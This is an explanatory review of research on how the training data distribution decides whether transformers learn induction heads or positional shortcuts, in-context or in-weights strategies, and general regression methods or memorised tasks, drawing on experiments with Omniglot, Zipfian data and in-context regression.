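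This theorem assumes unlimited training data. A second theorem gives the same result for a sufficiently large finite training set. If K gap lengths are equally common, the number of examples that guarantees the result for the step on M grows in proportion to K. More varied gap lengths therefore require more data, at least in the worst case the proof allows for.

### The cheapest sufficient variety

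Someone designing the training data could lower R by adding gap lengths or by making the gaps longer. If all lengths are equally common, the number of lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers, n, when the lengths start at 1, but only in proportion to n when they start near n. For example, if R must be at most 1/n (taking the unknown constant to be 1) and there are ten triggers, lengths starting at 1 would have to run to 12,367, while lengths starting at 10 could stop at 26.

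But longer sequences take more computation, because attention's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution with the lowest average ℓ² that still satisfies R ≤ 1/n. Under this limit, no gap length may contribute more than 1/n of the sum, so at least n lengths must contribute. The optimal distribution uses the n shortest lengths and makes their contributions equal. Since each length contributes q(ℓ)/ℓ, its share q(ℓ) must be proportional to ℓ. For three triggers, the optimal shares for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 tokens are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

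| Gap lengths, three triggers | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11, equally often | 0.331 | 46 |
| 3 to 7, equally often | 0.305 | 27 |
| 1, 2 and 3, with shares 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 | 0.333 | 6 |

This result has limits as a recipe. The proof of the threshold assumes gaps of at least 4 tokens, so it does not cover the optimal distribution for three triggers. If the gaps start at 4, the same reasoning gives shares of 4/15, 5/15 and 6/15 for gaps of 4, 5 and 6, with an average ℓ² of 27. The calculation also minimises the compute per example and does not account for how many examples training needs. Kawata and colleagues note that a different objective could have a different optimum.

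### Experiments with one layer and with three

Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer models on 8,192 sequences each, using every range of gap lengths with endpoints between 3 and 15. They tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. The total length of every test sequence also occurred in training, so a model using the positional shortcut would always copy from a specific wrong position.

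Raising the longest gap while keeping the shortest fixed tended to increase accuracy on these sequences. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range of gap lengths to succeed. Both results agree with the theory.

The theory also predicts where a model should look when it goes wrong, which helps to distinguish a positional shortcut from a plain failure to learn the task. Suppose the training gaps ranged from 3 to 8 and a test sequence has gaps of 1 and 9. The second trigger is at position 13 and the answer at position 3. Two errors are likely:

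- The model copies from position 7, the middle of the sequence, as if the gaps were equal.
- The model copies from position 5, where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger is.

The second error comes from an extra term in M that links the trigger itself to the positions where answers appeared in training. This link is strongest for the shortest gap because of the factor 1/T. It weakens as the number of triggers grows, so the error should be most common when there are few triggers.

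Both errors occurred, but they became rarer as the longest gap increased. Copying from the middle was most common when the shortest and longest gaps were close together. The measured rates are somewhat higher than the true failure rates because they include cases where the wrong position happened to contain the right token.

Kawata and colleagues also trained a more realistic transformer with three layers, each containing one attention head and an MLP. They trained all its weights together with AdamW, a standard optimizer, on 32,768 sequences with a single trigger. The shortest gaps ranged from 4 to 20 tokens and the longest from 4 to 40. More variety again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both positional errors, although the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model. Because there was only one trigger, this experiment did not test whether additional triggers make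 the induction head harder to learn.

### How far the proof carries over

An induction head normally takes two layers. The first adds the identity of the preceding token to each token's vector, and the second matches the latest token against those identities. The one-layer model skips the first step because its input vectors already contain the preceding token's identity. This gives the induction head an advantage, since the positional shortcut doesn't need that information. An ordinary transformer may therefore require more varied data than the proof suggests. The three-layer model showed the same trend without this help, so the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

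Training in the proof also ends after one step on each matrix. The theorem does not cover later steps, though they would probably not replace a shortcut that makes no errors on the training data. The three-layer experiment doesn't show whether longer training would replace the shortcut, because training stopped as soon as accuracy on equal gaps exceeded 90%.

The model also has a separate code for every absolute position. Many language models instead encode the distance between tokens, which would allow different shortcuts. In this task, the answer lies ℓ + 1 tokens before the second trigger. If all gaps had the same length, a model could always copy the token at that distance, but with several gap lengths, distance alone would not identify the answer. Kawata and colleagues leave open which positional shortcuts models that encode distance learn.

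In addition, the trigger's continuation always repeats in this task, whereas in ordinary text a repeated word often has a different continuation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, examined how much repetition an induction head needs. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two properties:

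- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence with some other token after them.
- Reliability is the probability that such a token has the same continuation again.

They trained 60 small transformers on different combinations of frequency and reliability. When frequency was 10%, induction heads formed at every reliability they tried except 10% and 20%. When reliability was 10%, none formed at any frequency. In a model fitted to these results, the strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Varying the distances between repetitions may therefore have little effect if the repetitions seldom predict the next token.

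### When more data changes the mechanism

Kawata and colleagues prove that even unlimited data do not remove the shortcut if the gap lengths are too uniform. By contrast, the amount of data was decisive in a model that Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. They distinguish positional attention, in which tokens attend to each other based on position, from semantic attention, which is based on meaning.

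Cui and colleagues study a single attention layer, the student, that learns to imitate a fixed function, the teacher. The teacher mixes the tokens of a sentence partly according to their content and partly according to their position. They calculated which weights minimise the student's training loss when the token vectors have very many dimensions, d, and the number of training examples is α · d. As α increases, these weights switch abruptly from positional attention to semantic (content-based) attention. The value of α at which they switch depends on how the teacher combines content and position.

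With enough data, the student learned semantic attention and outperformed a linear model that can use only position.

More data helps here because positional attention reproduces only part of what the teacher does. It leaves an error on every example, so the total error grows with the dataset. This matches the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a more complex rule becomes worthwhile once it saves more bits across all examples than it takes to describe the added complexity.

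In the copying task, the positional shortcut fits the training data as well as the induction head does, so adding examples from the same distribution would not give the induction head an advantage in loss. A different mix of gap lengths can still change which one the model learns, because it changes which pattern the first gradient step reinforces most.

Cui and colleagues locate the lowest point of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach, while Kawata and colleagues follow gradient descent but only for its first steps. This difference can matter in practice. When Cui and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence, they found two separate minima of the loss, one for each mechanism, and a training run could settle in either.

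### Do longer contexts help or hinder induction heads?

The max-sum ratio implies that longer gaps favour the induction head, but *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that longer contexts delay its appearance. A two-layer transformer was given a list of N item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and trained to output that item's label. The time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of N, so doubling the number of pairs would take about four times as long.

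Their analysis explains the delay. They proved that in a simplified transformer, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these were enough to form the induction head, and they emerged in a fixed order:

1. The output layer learns to output what attention retrieves. Attention is still uniform at this stage, so the correct label is only one of N in the average, and the gradient is proportional to 1/N.
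2. The second attention layer learns to match the final item with the right label. It depends on the first layer to connect each label with its item, and the untrained first layer does this only weakly. The gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N².
3. The first layer learns to attend from each label to the item before it. By now the gradient is strong, so this happens quickly.

The formal bounds assume that only these three quantities can change and that the vectors for items, labels and positions do not overlap. Experiments confirmed the quadratic growth.

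This result is consistent with the one about gap lengths. Muşat and colleagues measured how long an induction head takes to form, whereas the max-sum ratio concerns whether the head is stronger than a competing shortcut. Their task has no positional shortcut. They generate the position codes at random for each sequence, so the model cannot learn to copy from a fixed place even when the answer is always the label of the last pair.

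Both effects appear in the equations of Kawata and colleagues. With one trigger, lengthening the gaps from 3–8 tokens to 10–15 raises the ratio of the induction term to the strongest positional link from 4.1 to 5.0. But the induction term itself shrinks to about 23% of its former strength, because in the full expression it depends on the square of the average of 1/T. The proof compensates by requiring a larger learning rate. With a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps, training on longer gaps could end before a working induction head forms.

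Ordinary language modelling complicates the picture, because a longer context also means that the model sees more text in each update. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on English web text with contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Using these models and existing ones with up to 7 billion parameters, they fitted a formula for when induction heads emerge, where B is the number of sequences per update, C the context length and c a constant:

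updates = c / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)
tokens = c · B^0.63 · C^0.38

According to this formula, doubling the context length makes induction heads form after about 35% fewer updates but about 30% more tokens. Model size had no significant effect. The formula's predictions for tokens correlated with the observed values at 0.986.

Longer contexts in natural text also contain more repeated word pairs. To isolate the effect of this repetition, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context length fixed and varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads strengthen faster once they had appeared, but had no significant effect on when they appeared. This suggests that longer contexts make induction heads appear after fewer updates mainly because each update includes more tokens.

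A third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer context puts more distance and more distracting tokens between the two occurrences. Aoyama and colleagues use this effect to explain why Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that longer contexts delayed emergence on a synthetic recall task. That task isolates the difficulty of finding the right token. In Aoyama and colleagues' own experiments, the additional text and repetition seem to have outweighed that difficulty.

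## Which training data make a model use its context instead of its memory?

A model can use memory, as well as positional shortcuts, in place of an induction head. If a fact appeared often enough in training, the model can answer from its weights instead of from the prompt.

Whether using context or memory counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Suppose a shop gives an assistant this year's price list, and a customer asks what a lamp costs. The intended rule is to read the list. Recalling last year's price is a shortcut that works for every lamp whose price hasn't changed. But if someone asks for the capital of Peru in a conversation about Chile, the intended rule is to recall it, and copying a capital from the conversation would be the shortcut.

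### Testing for context and memory

Most experiments on this choice again use lists of item-label pairs, followed by a query item whose label the model has to predict. Suppose that in training an owl always has the label 1, a dog 7 and a fox 4. Given "dog 7, owl 1, fox 4, owl", the model can find the answer by reading the context or by remembering the label for owls. Three tests separate the strategies:

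| Test | Sequence | Answer from context | Answer from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context test (new items) | yak 7, emu 4, yak ? | 7 | none |
| In-weights test (query missing from context) | yak 7, emu 4, owl ? | none | 1 |
| Conflict test (familiar item, changed label) | owl 7, emu 4, owl ? | 7 | 1 |

The in-context and in-weights tests measure whether a model can use each strategy, while the conflict test measures which one it uses when both are available. Neither answer to the conflict test is wrong, because the training data never specified which source should take priority.

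Almost every word appears in a large language model's training data, so new words are hard to find. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) solves this by replacing the vectors of chosen words with random ones, so that the model can rely only on context.

### Burstiness, rare classes and changing labels

Early large language models learned in context even though nobody had designed them to. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* whether the statistics of natural text were responsible. Words in text are bursty, meaning they occur in clusters. Most words are also rare, and many change meaning with context.

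They tested these properties on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, and each character normally kept one label throughout training. In bursty sequences, the query's character appeared in three of the eight pairs. Another character appeared in three more, so the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random, so the context almost never contained the query's character.

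More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. This makes sense, because the context strategy only works when the context contains the answer. Three other changes had the same effect, and all of them make memorising harder:

- **More classes.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies raised it to 12,800. Memory has to store every character separately, while one context rule covers them all.
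- **Changing labels.** Each character had several possible labels, and one of them applied throughout a given sequence. Memory could then narrow down the answer but not determine it.
- **Variation within a class.** In-context learning was stronger when a character came in 20 different drawings than when it was always the same image.

The last result surprised the researchers because varied drawings also make the context harder to use, but the variation hampered memory more. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough without the other. The architecture also mattered, because recurrent networks of similar size trained on the same data stayed at chance on the in-context test.

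In these experiments every class was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Stephanie Chan and colleagues then used Zipfian distributions, in which the r-th most common class has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 0, where all classes are equally common, the models learned only from context. As α rose, they got better at memorising the common classes and worse at learning from context. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, they did well on both tests. They did not memorise the rare classes at any α.

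### How the circuit forms

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much simpler network, with two single-head attention layers and a small classifier on top. The items were points scattered around class centres instead of images. This network also learned both strategies at α = 1, but it memorised only the common classes.

Reddy explains this as a race between memorising and in-context learning, which the network learns independently. More classes and more variation slow down memorising, while more copies of the item in the context speed up in-context learning. Whichever strategy first brings the loss near zero leaves the other with almost no gradient, much as in gradient starvation. At α = 1, the network memorises the common classes quickly, but the many rare ones still contribute enough loss to drive in-context learning.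 Once the network can use the context, it stops memorising. At higher α, the rare classes contribute too little loss to drive in-context learning.

In-context learning developed in two phases. At first accuracy rose slowly, although the attention patterns still looked unstructured. The network was learning to pick a label from the context at random, regardless of the query. With 32 possible labels and 8 of them in the context, this raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Then accuracy jumped as an induction head formed. The network's first layer linked each label to its item, and the second matched the query to the right label.

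To find out which of these changes mattered, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that had only three adjustable numbers. These numbers controlled how strongly tokens attend to their predecessors, how strongly the query attends to the matching label, and how strongly it attends to labels in general. The jump still occurred with the third number fixed at zero, so the induction head can form without a general preference for labels. With a classifier on top, the other two numbers were enough to reproduce all the effects of the data.

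Reddy found that this network always ended up relying on memory when even a fraction of its training sequences were not bursty, because using context could no longer achieve the lowest loss. The larger network trained on Omniglot, however, learned to use context with 10% non-bursty sequences, at least for part of its training.

### When is memory more accurate?

Speed matters less if training continues until both strategies are well developed. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the errors that remain. Its theoretical model has a memory predictor, a context predictor and a gate. For each input, the gate picks the predictor with the lower expected error on new data.

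The memory predictor can simply count how often an item has had each label. It adds half a count to every label, so that none gets a probability of zero. If there are ten possible labels and an item had the same one in all N training examples, memory gives that label the probability

(N + 0.5) / (N + 5)

This is 70% after 10 examples and 96% after 100.

The context predictor takes an average of the labels in the context, with more weight on items that resemble the query. Irrelevant labels always keep some weight, so they cause errors that more training cannot fully remove. In the worst case, the predictor weights all labels equally. With eight labels in the context, memory then overtakes it at these points (leaving out a small correction):

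| Correct labels in the context | Probability from context | Memory is better after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 4 examples |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 13 examples |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 31 examples |

A context predictor that gives more weight to similar items outperforms memory for longer. With the sharpest weighting in one of the paper's examples, seven correct labels out of eight give a probability of 98%, and memory needs about 230 examples to do better.

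These thresholds apply to each item separately, so a model can use memory for common items and context for rare ones. The thresholds are higher when the context is better, and a designer can control the quality of the context. If the model sees a rare item often enough during longer training, it switches to memory for that item too, which is one reason in-context learning can fade.

In practice, training cannot use a network's error on future data. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that the gate can still come close to the best choice in hindsight if training updates it on a stream of new examples. Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts on artificial data and on Omniglot. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, and the model lost some of its ability to use its context. The competition between memory and context therefore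 also affects models that have already learned to use both.

### The same switch in transformers and people

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave small transformers and people nearly the same task. Seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with the query picture in the middle. The correct digit was three places clockwise from the copy of the query picture on the ring. Participants had to discover this rule from feedback or memorise the digit for each picture.

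In their first experiment, they varied the Zipf exponent. Over 150 training trials, a person in the α = 0 group saw 150 different query pictures. The most common picture appeared 25 times at α = 1, 92 times at α = 2 and 139 times at α = 4. The two extremes gave opposite results:

| Training data | Transformers: in-context / in-weights | People: in-context / in-weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 0) | about 100% / about 10% | 86% / 7% |
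| Highly skewed (α = 4) | about 10% / about 100% | 17% / 97% |

Random guessing gives 10%. Both transformers and people switched strategies near α = 1, and the conflict test showed the same pattern. The human results held in a preregistered replication with a second group of participants. Training accuracy barely revealed the difference in strategy, since people did about equally well at every α, and so did the transformers except at α = 1.

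Across all exponents, 26.7% of the transformers learned only from context and 66.7% only from memory. The remaining 6.7% scored above chance on both tests, but poorly. They had memorised some pictures and otherwise picked a random digit from the context, as Reddy's network did in its slow phase. Picking from the context raises accuracy from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7. These models had all trained at α = 1 and had not fully learned the training task. The percentages depend on how many models the researchers trained at each exponent, so they are not general rates for transformers.

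At α = 1, models trained on the same distribution ended up with different strategies, possibly because their random initial weights differed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) found that the initial weights of a simplified transformer determined which of several in-context circuits became dominant, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Those circuits were all ways of using the context, so the result only suggests that initial weights might also affect the choice between context and memory.

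Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also found that a transformer trained on uniform data had formed a variant of an induction head to find the answer in its context. Its first layer linked each picture to the digit three places later, whereas a standard induction head links each token to the next one.

For comparison, human participants saw a blurred screen and used the mouse to uncover a small part of it. People trained on uniform data visited the matching picture in 84.5% of the in-context trials and the correct digit in 82.8%. For people trained on skewed data, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%. Successful participants looked for the matching picture, then moved to its digit, while the transformer linked all pictures to their digits at once. The mouse movements show which information people used and in what order, but the similarity between people and transformers does not establish that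 they compute the answer in the same way.

The training distribution had the same effect in a task other than copying, where transformers had to infer from "A > B" and "B > C" that A > C. They used the context after training on uniform data and their memory after training on skewed data.

### Can one model learn both?

In their second experiment, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half of the query pictures from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with α = 2. With this mixture, about 31 of 50 transformers (62%) and 17 of 50 people (34%) did well on both tests.

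Group averages alone would not have shown this. If half of a group learned only from context and half only from memory, both groups without errors, the average would be 55% on each test although nobody had learned both. The researchers therefore calculated an index for each individual:

index = (in-context accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9 × (in-weights accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9

The score is zero if either accuracy is at chance and one if both are perfect. People trained on the mixture averaged 0.27, compared with −0.02 for uniform data and 0.08 for α = 2.

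The mixture has fewer moderately common items than a Zipfian distribution. In the human experiments at α = 1, the most common picture accounted for 17% of the trials, and pictures that appeared only once accounted for 28%. In the mixture, these shares were about 31% and at least half. The mixture therefore has both more repetition, which supports memory, and more new items, which support the context strategy. The researchers shuffled the two kinds of trial together, and the result for transformers depended on this shuffling.

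Reddy had found something similar with another mixture. Some sequences contained new classes with random labels, which the network could predict only from the context. In some of the other sequences, the context did not reliably contain the answer. The network had to use both context and memory to reach zero loss, and it learned to do both.

### Why do the results for Zipfian data differ?

Stephanie Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained at α = 1 learned both strategies, whereas Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found no transformer that learned both well on Zipfian data. Their experiments differed in several ways:

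| | 2022 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 2, and up to 10 in further tests |
| Copies of the query item in the context | 3, in 90% of sequences | 1, in every sequence |
| In-context test | choice between 2 labels | choice among 10 labels |
| In-weights test | the 10 most common classes | items drawn as often as in training |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Results | averages over 3 runs | each model separately |

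Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield attribute the difference to averaging. If some runs learn from context and others from memory, the average can make it look as if every model did both. This is possible, but it could explain only part of a strong result. If each of the three runs were perfect at one strategy and at chance on the other, the averages on the two tests could not both exceed 67%. Higher averages on both would require at least one run with both abilities.

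Differences between the tests may explain more. The 2022 in-context test compared only the scores of the two labels in the context, even if the model scored another label higher. When Stephanie Chan and colleagues allowed all labels, the models trained at α = 1 remained above chance but scored lower, because they less often answered with a label from the context. They could distinguish the right label from the other one in the context but did not always use that information to answer. The 2026 test counted only the model's actual answer.

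The 2022 in-weights test was also easier. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of all draws. A model that had memorised only those ten would score 100% on the 2022 test. On a test that draws items at their training frequencies and has ten possible labels, the same model would score about 36%, including lucky guesses.

The training data may also have contributed. In the 2022 data, one sequence in ten was not bursty, so memory remained useful even after the model had learned to use the context. In the 2026 data, the context always contained the answer, so memorising helped little once the model could use the context. However, Reddy's network learned both to memorise and to use its context at α = 1, although that context also always contained the query's class.

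Model size is a less likely explanation, because Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield got the same result with larger models, and their small model could hold both strategies when it trained on the mixture. Their much shorter training could matter, since some of their models at α = 1 had not finished learning. Settling the question would require training models on the same Zipfian data and reporting each run under both scoring methods. The evidence for getting both abilities is stronger for the mixture, because it worked on the stricter tests and in individual models.

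### From repeated items to similar ones

In these artificial tasks, the context either contains the query item or it doesn't. In real tasks, the input can be related to the examples in its context to varying degrees. A sentence to be translated, for instance, may share a phrase, a topic or nothing with the examples in the prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces burstiness with the similarity between the input and the examples in its context.

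They fine-tuned four open language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts that contained up to five solved examples. This kind of training should teach a model the task and also preserve its ability to use new examples later. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the examples:

- **Random:** the examples have no particular relation to the input.
- **Similar:** they are the closest matches in the training data.
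- **Contrastive:** some prompts contain random examples, some contain the closest matches, and some contain one similar example among random ones. A share of the prompts also includes a paraphrase of the input together with its correct answer.

The tests covered translation from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, in 32 combinations of model, language and test set. When the prompt contained a closely related example, models trained with random examples gained almost nothing from it and did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Models trained with similar examples used close matches well but were weaker when there were none. Contrastive training worked well however similar the examples in the prompt were.

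The results for writing database queries and for translating requests into a formal language were broadly similar. On the database task, training with similar examples did no harm when close matches were missing, because the pool of examples was so small that even the closest matches were often not close.

Randomly chosen examples in the prompt seldom help with the input, so a model can reduce its loss by learning the task in its weights and ignoring the prompt. If all the examples are similar to the input, the model can copy from any of them without checking which one is relevant. Burstiness alone does not prevent this copying. In the Omniglot experiments, a second character also appeared three times, which forced the model to distinguish between the labels in the context.

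Malu and colleagues developed a conflict test for this kind of copying. For example, when the input is "The court rejected the appeal", the prompt contains the paraphrase "The appeal was turned down by the court", paired with the translation of "The harvest was good". All the other examples also have wrong translations. A model that matches the input with its paraphrase should answer with the translation of the harvest sentence. The copy score measures how closely the answer resembles any of the other translations in the prompt.

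Models trained with similar examples had higher copy scores than the others. A model that ignores the prompt and translates correctly from memory would also get a high score, because the shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation of the input next to some other sentence. Translating from memory probably does not explain the difference, since the models trained with random examples relied most on their weights but had lower copy scores.

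Two other measures were tracked during training. The first compared a model's answers given random examples with its answers given none, to see how much it relied on its weights. The second measured how closely the model's answer followed a correctly translated paraphrase when one was added. Reliance on the weights grew under random training, and almost as much under contrastive training. Use of the paraphrase steadily declined under random training but held steady or increased under contrastive training.

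Removing the paraphrases from the contrastive mixture lowered accuracy on inputs with a very close match in the prompt, while removing the similar real examples lowered it on inputs with a moderately close match. The exact proportions mattered little within the range tested. But the method needs another model to write the paraphrases, and the researchers did not compare methods using the same amount of compute. They also tested only short inputs with at most five examples, so it is unclear whether the mixture would help with long documents or many examples, where the prompt is likely to contain both close and distant matches already.

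## How do the number of tasks and the length of training change what is learned?

In the tasks so far, a model that used its context usually only had to find the right label and copy it. In-context linear regression is harder because the model has to calculate the answer from examples in the prompt. For this task, researchers can also work out exactly what an ideal model would answer if it had memorised the training tasks, and what it would answer if it could solve new ones.

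### Two ways to solve a regression prompt

Each prompt shows pairs of inputs and outputs from one hidden linear function, followed by a new input. The outputs are

y = w · x + noise

A "task" is one function, defined by a vector w that stays the same throughout a prompt. Before training, the experimenters draw M of these functions at random. Every training prompt uses one of them, with fresh inputs and noise.

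A model that remembers all M functions can check how well each one fits the examples, then average them accordingly:

estimate of w = p₁ · w₁ + … + p_M · w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of function i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training functions. Ridge regression instead estimates w from the examples alone:

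estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, which limits the error caused by noise when there are few examples.

With one-dimensional inputs, the ridge estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Suppose the training set contains only the functions y = x and y = −x, and the noise variance is 0.25. If every example has x = 1 and happens to be free of noise, the two predictors estimate w as follows:

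| Hidden function | Examples in the prompt | Averaging predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| y = x (in training) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| y = 2x (new) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| y = 2x (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The averaging predictor identifies y = x after a single example, while ridge regression needs more. But when the true function is y = 2x, the averaging predictor settles on y = x, the closest function among its training tasks, and further examples do not help.

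If the goal is a model that can handle any linear function, ridge regression is the intended rule and averaging over remembered functions is a shortcut. This shortcut has a lower training loss than ridge regression, so it is surprising that transformers ever learn anything else. In the copying task, by contrast, the positional shortcut and the induction head fitted the training data equally well.

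### How many functions are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sets of up to about a million functions, with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. Models trained on 64 or fewer functions behaved like the averaging predictor and did poorly on new functions. As the number of functions grew, the models' predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression.

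The researchers then increased the number of training prompts without adding functions. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, the extra training favoured memorising the functions, as expected. Above it, the extra training made the models more like ridge regression, even though averaging would have given a lower training loss. Averaging was still clearly worse than ridge regression on new functions, so the two predictors had not simply become alike.

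The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension of the inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is slow compared with the number of functions needed to cover the space evenly, which rises exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold.

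Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, to test whether models resembled ridge regression only because training had ended too early. They found the same threshold in the number of functions. Well below it, models first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. Each doubling of the number of functions delayed this turning point by about 39%. Above the threshold, no turning point appeared during the run.

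### A wide range of tasks instead of a large number

A model can be trained on many functions that are all similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) changed how widely the training functions varied instead of how many there were. They represented each function as a direction in ten-dimensional space and drew the training functions from a cap, meaning all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. A 90° cap contains half of all directions, and a 180° cap contains all of them. Every prompt used a newly drawn function, so the models could not rely on memorising a short list of functions.

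Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well in every direction, including the direction opposite the cap. When the outputs were noisy, the threshold was about 135°.

These angles make the untrained region look larger than it is. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions and a 135° cap more than 99%. The models learned a fully general solution only when training covered nearly the whole space. Even then, the untrained functions near the opposite pole were at least 55° from the nearest training function.

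Partial generalisation began with much smaller caps. The best possible predictor for the training data never estimates a function outside the cap, because it assigns such functions zero probability. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more outperformed this predictor on functions near the opposite pole, although a 45° cap contains less than 1% of all directions.

Narrow training also helped when the prompt contained few examples. Because the specialised models had fewer possible functions to rule out, they beat ordinary least squares, a standard method that makes no assumption about which functions are likely.

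Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying the cap's angle and the number of functions (from 4 to 2,048). Some models failed on new functions even inside the cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Success outside the cap depended on both variables, so the number of tasks in a dataset is not enough to predict whether a model will learn a general method.

### Several families of tasks at once

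Diversity can also mean training on different kinds of function. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports that this variety sped up learning by shortening the plateau, a long stretch early in training when the loss barely falls. After the plateau, the model quickly learns to use the examples.

Kim and colleagues trained transformers on combinations of six families. Four were kinds of regression, and two were sparse parities, which are parity tasks with only two or three hidden bits. The table shows how many training steps the transformers took to leave the plateau, averaged over all combinations that included the family named at the top.

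| Families trained together | Linear regression | Sparse parity, two bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 6,100 | 16,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

Each batch contained equal numbers of prompts from each family, so the reduction in data per family was even larger than the reduction in steps. With six families, the model left the plateau after seeing about as many linear-regression prompts as 320 steps of single-family training would contain, compared with 9,000 steps when it trained on linear regression alone.

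During the plateau, the models learned to identify the family of functions from the examples, but not the particular function, and gave the best answer possible without knowing it. For example, if the weight vectors of the linear functions had an average of μ, the model answered μ · x. This is also a shortcut, but a temporary one, because it leaves a large error that training can still reduce.

Kim and colleagues attribute the faster learning to a structure that the families share, so that practice on one helps with the others. However, adding other families did not shorten the plateau of RegBench, where a model has to infer the rules of an artificial language, even though adding RegBench shortened theirs. The experiments measured how soon a model starts to learn from its examples, but because each prompt used a new function, they did not test whether this kind of variety discourages memorising.

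### In-context learning can fade

A model that has learned to use its context may lose this ability if training continues, which is called transience. The turning points found by Raventós and colleagues are one example. Singh, Chan and colleagues also found transience in the Omniglot task, using training data in which every context contained the query's character (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023).

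Earlier experiments with these settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose and then declined, while the model slowly got better at answering from its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer monitoring only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

The context was enough to solve every training sequence in these experiments, so missing answers do not explain why the model turned to memory. Making the model deeper did not consistently help, and the same decline occurred when the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA language models.

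### Strategies that compete and share parts

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what replaces in-context learning. It used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and put only two image-label pairs in each context. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it remembers the label for each character but can give that label only if it appears in the context.

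Suppose again that in training an owl always has the label 1, a dog 7 and a fox 4. These tests distinguish the strategies:

| Test sequence | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 1, fox 4, owl ? | guess | 1 | 1 |
| dog 7, fox 4, owl ? | guess | guess | 1 |
| owl 4, fox 1, owl ? | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The fully trained model answered the first kind of sequence correctly almost every time but was close to chance on the second. On the third kind, where the label in the context conflicted with the remembered one, the model switched during training from giving the context's label to giving the remembered one.

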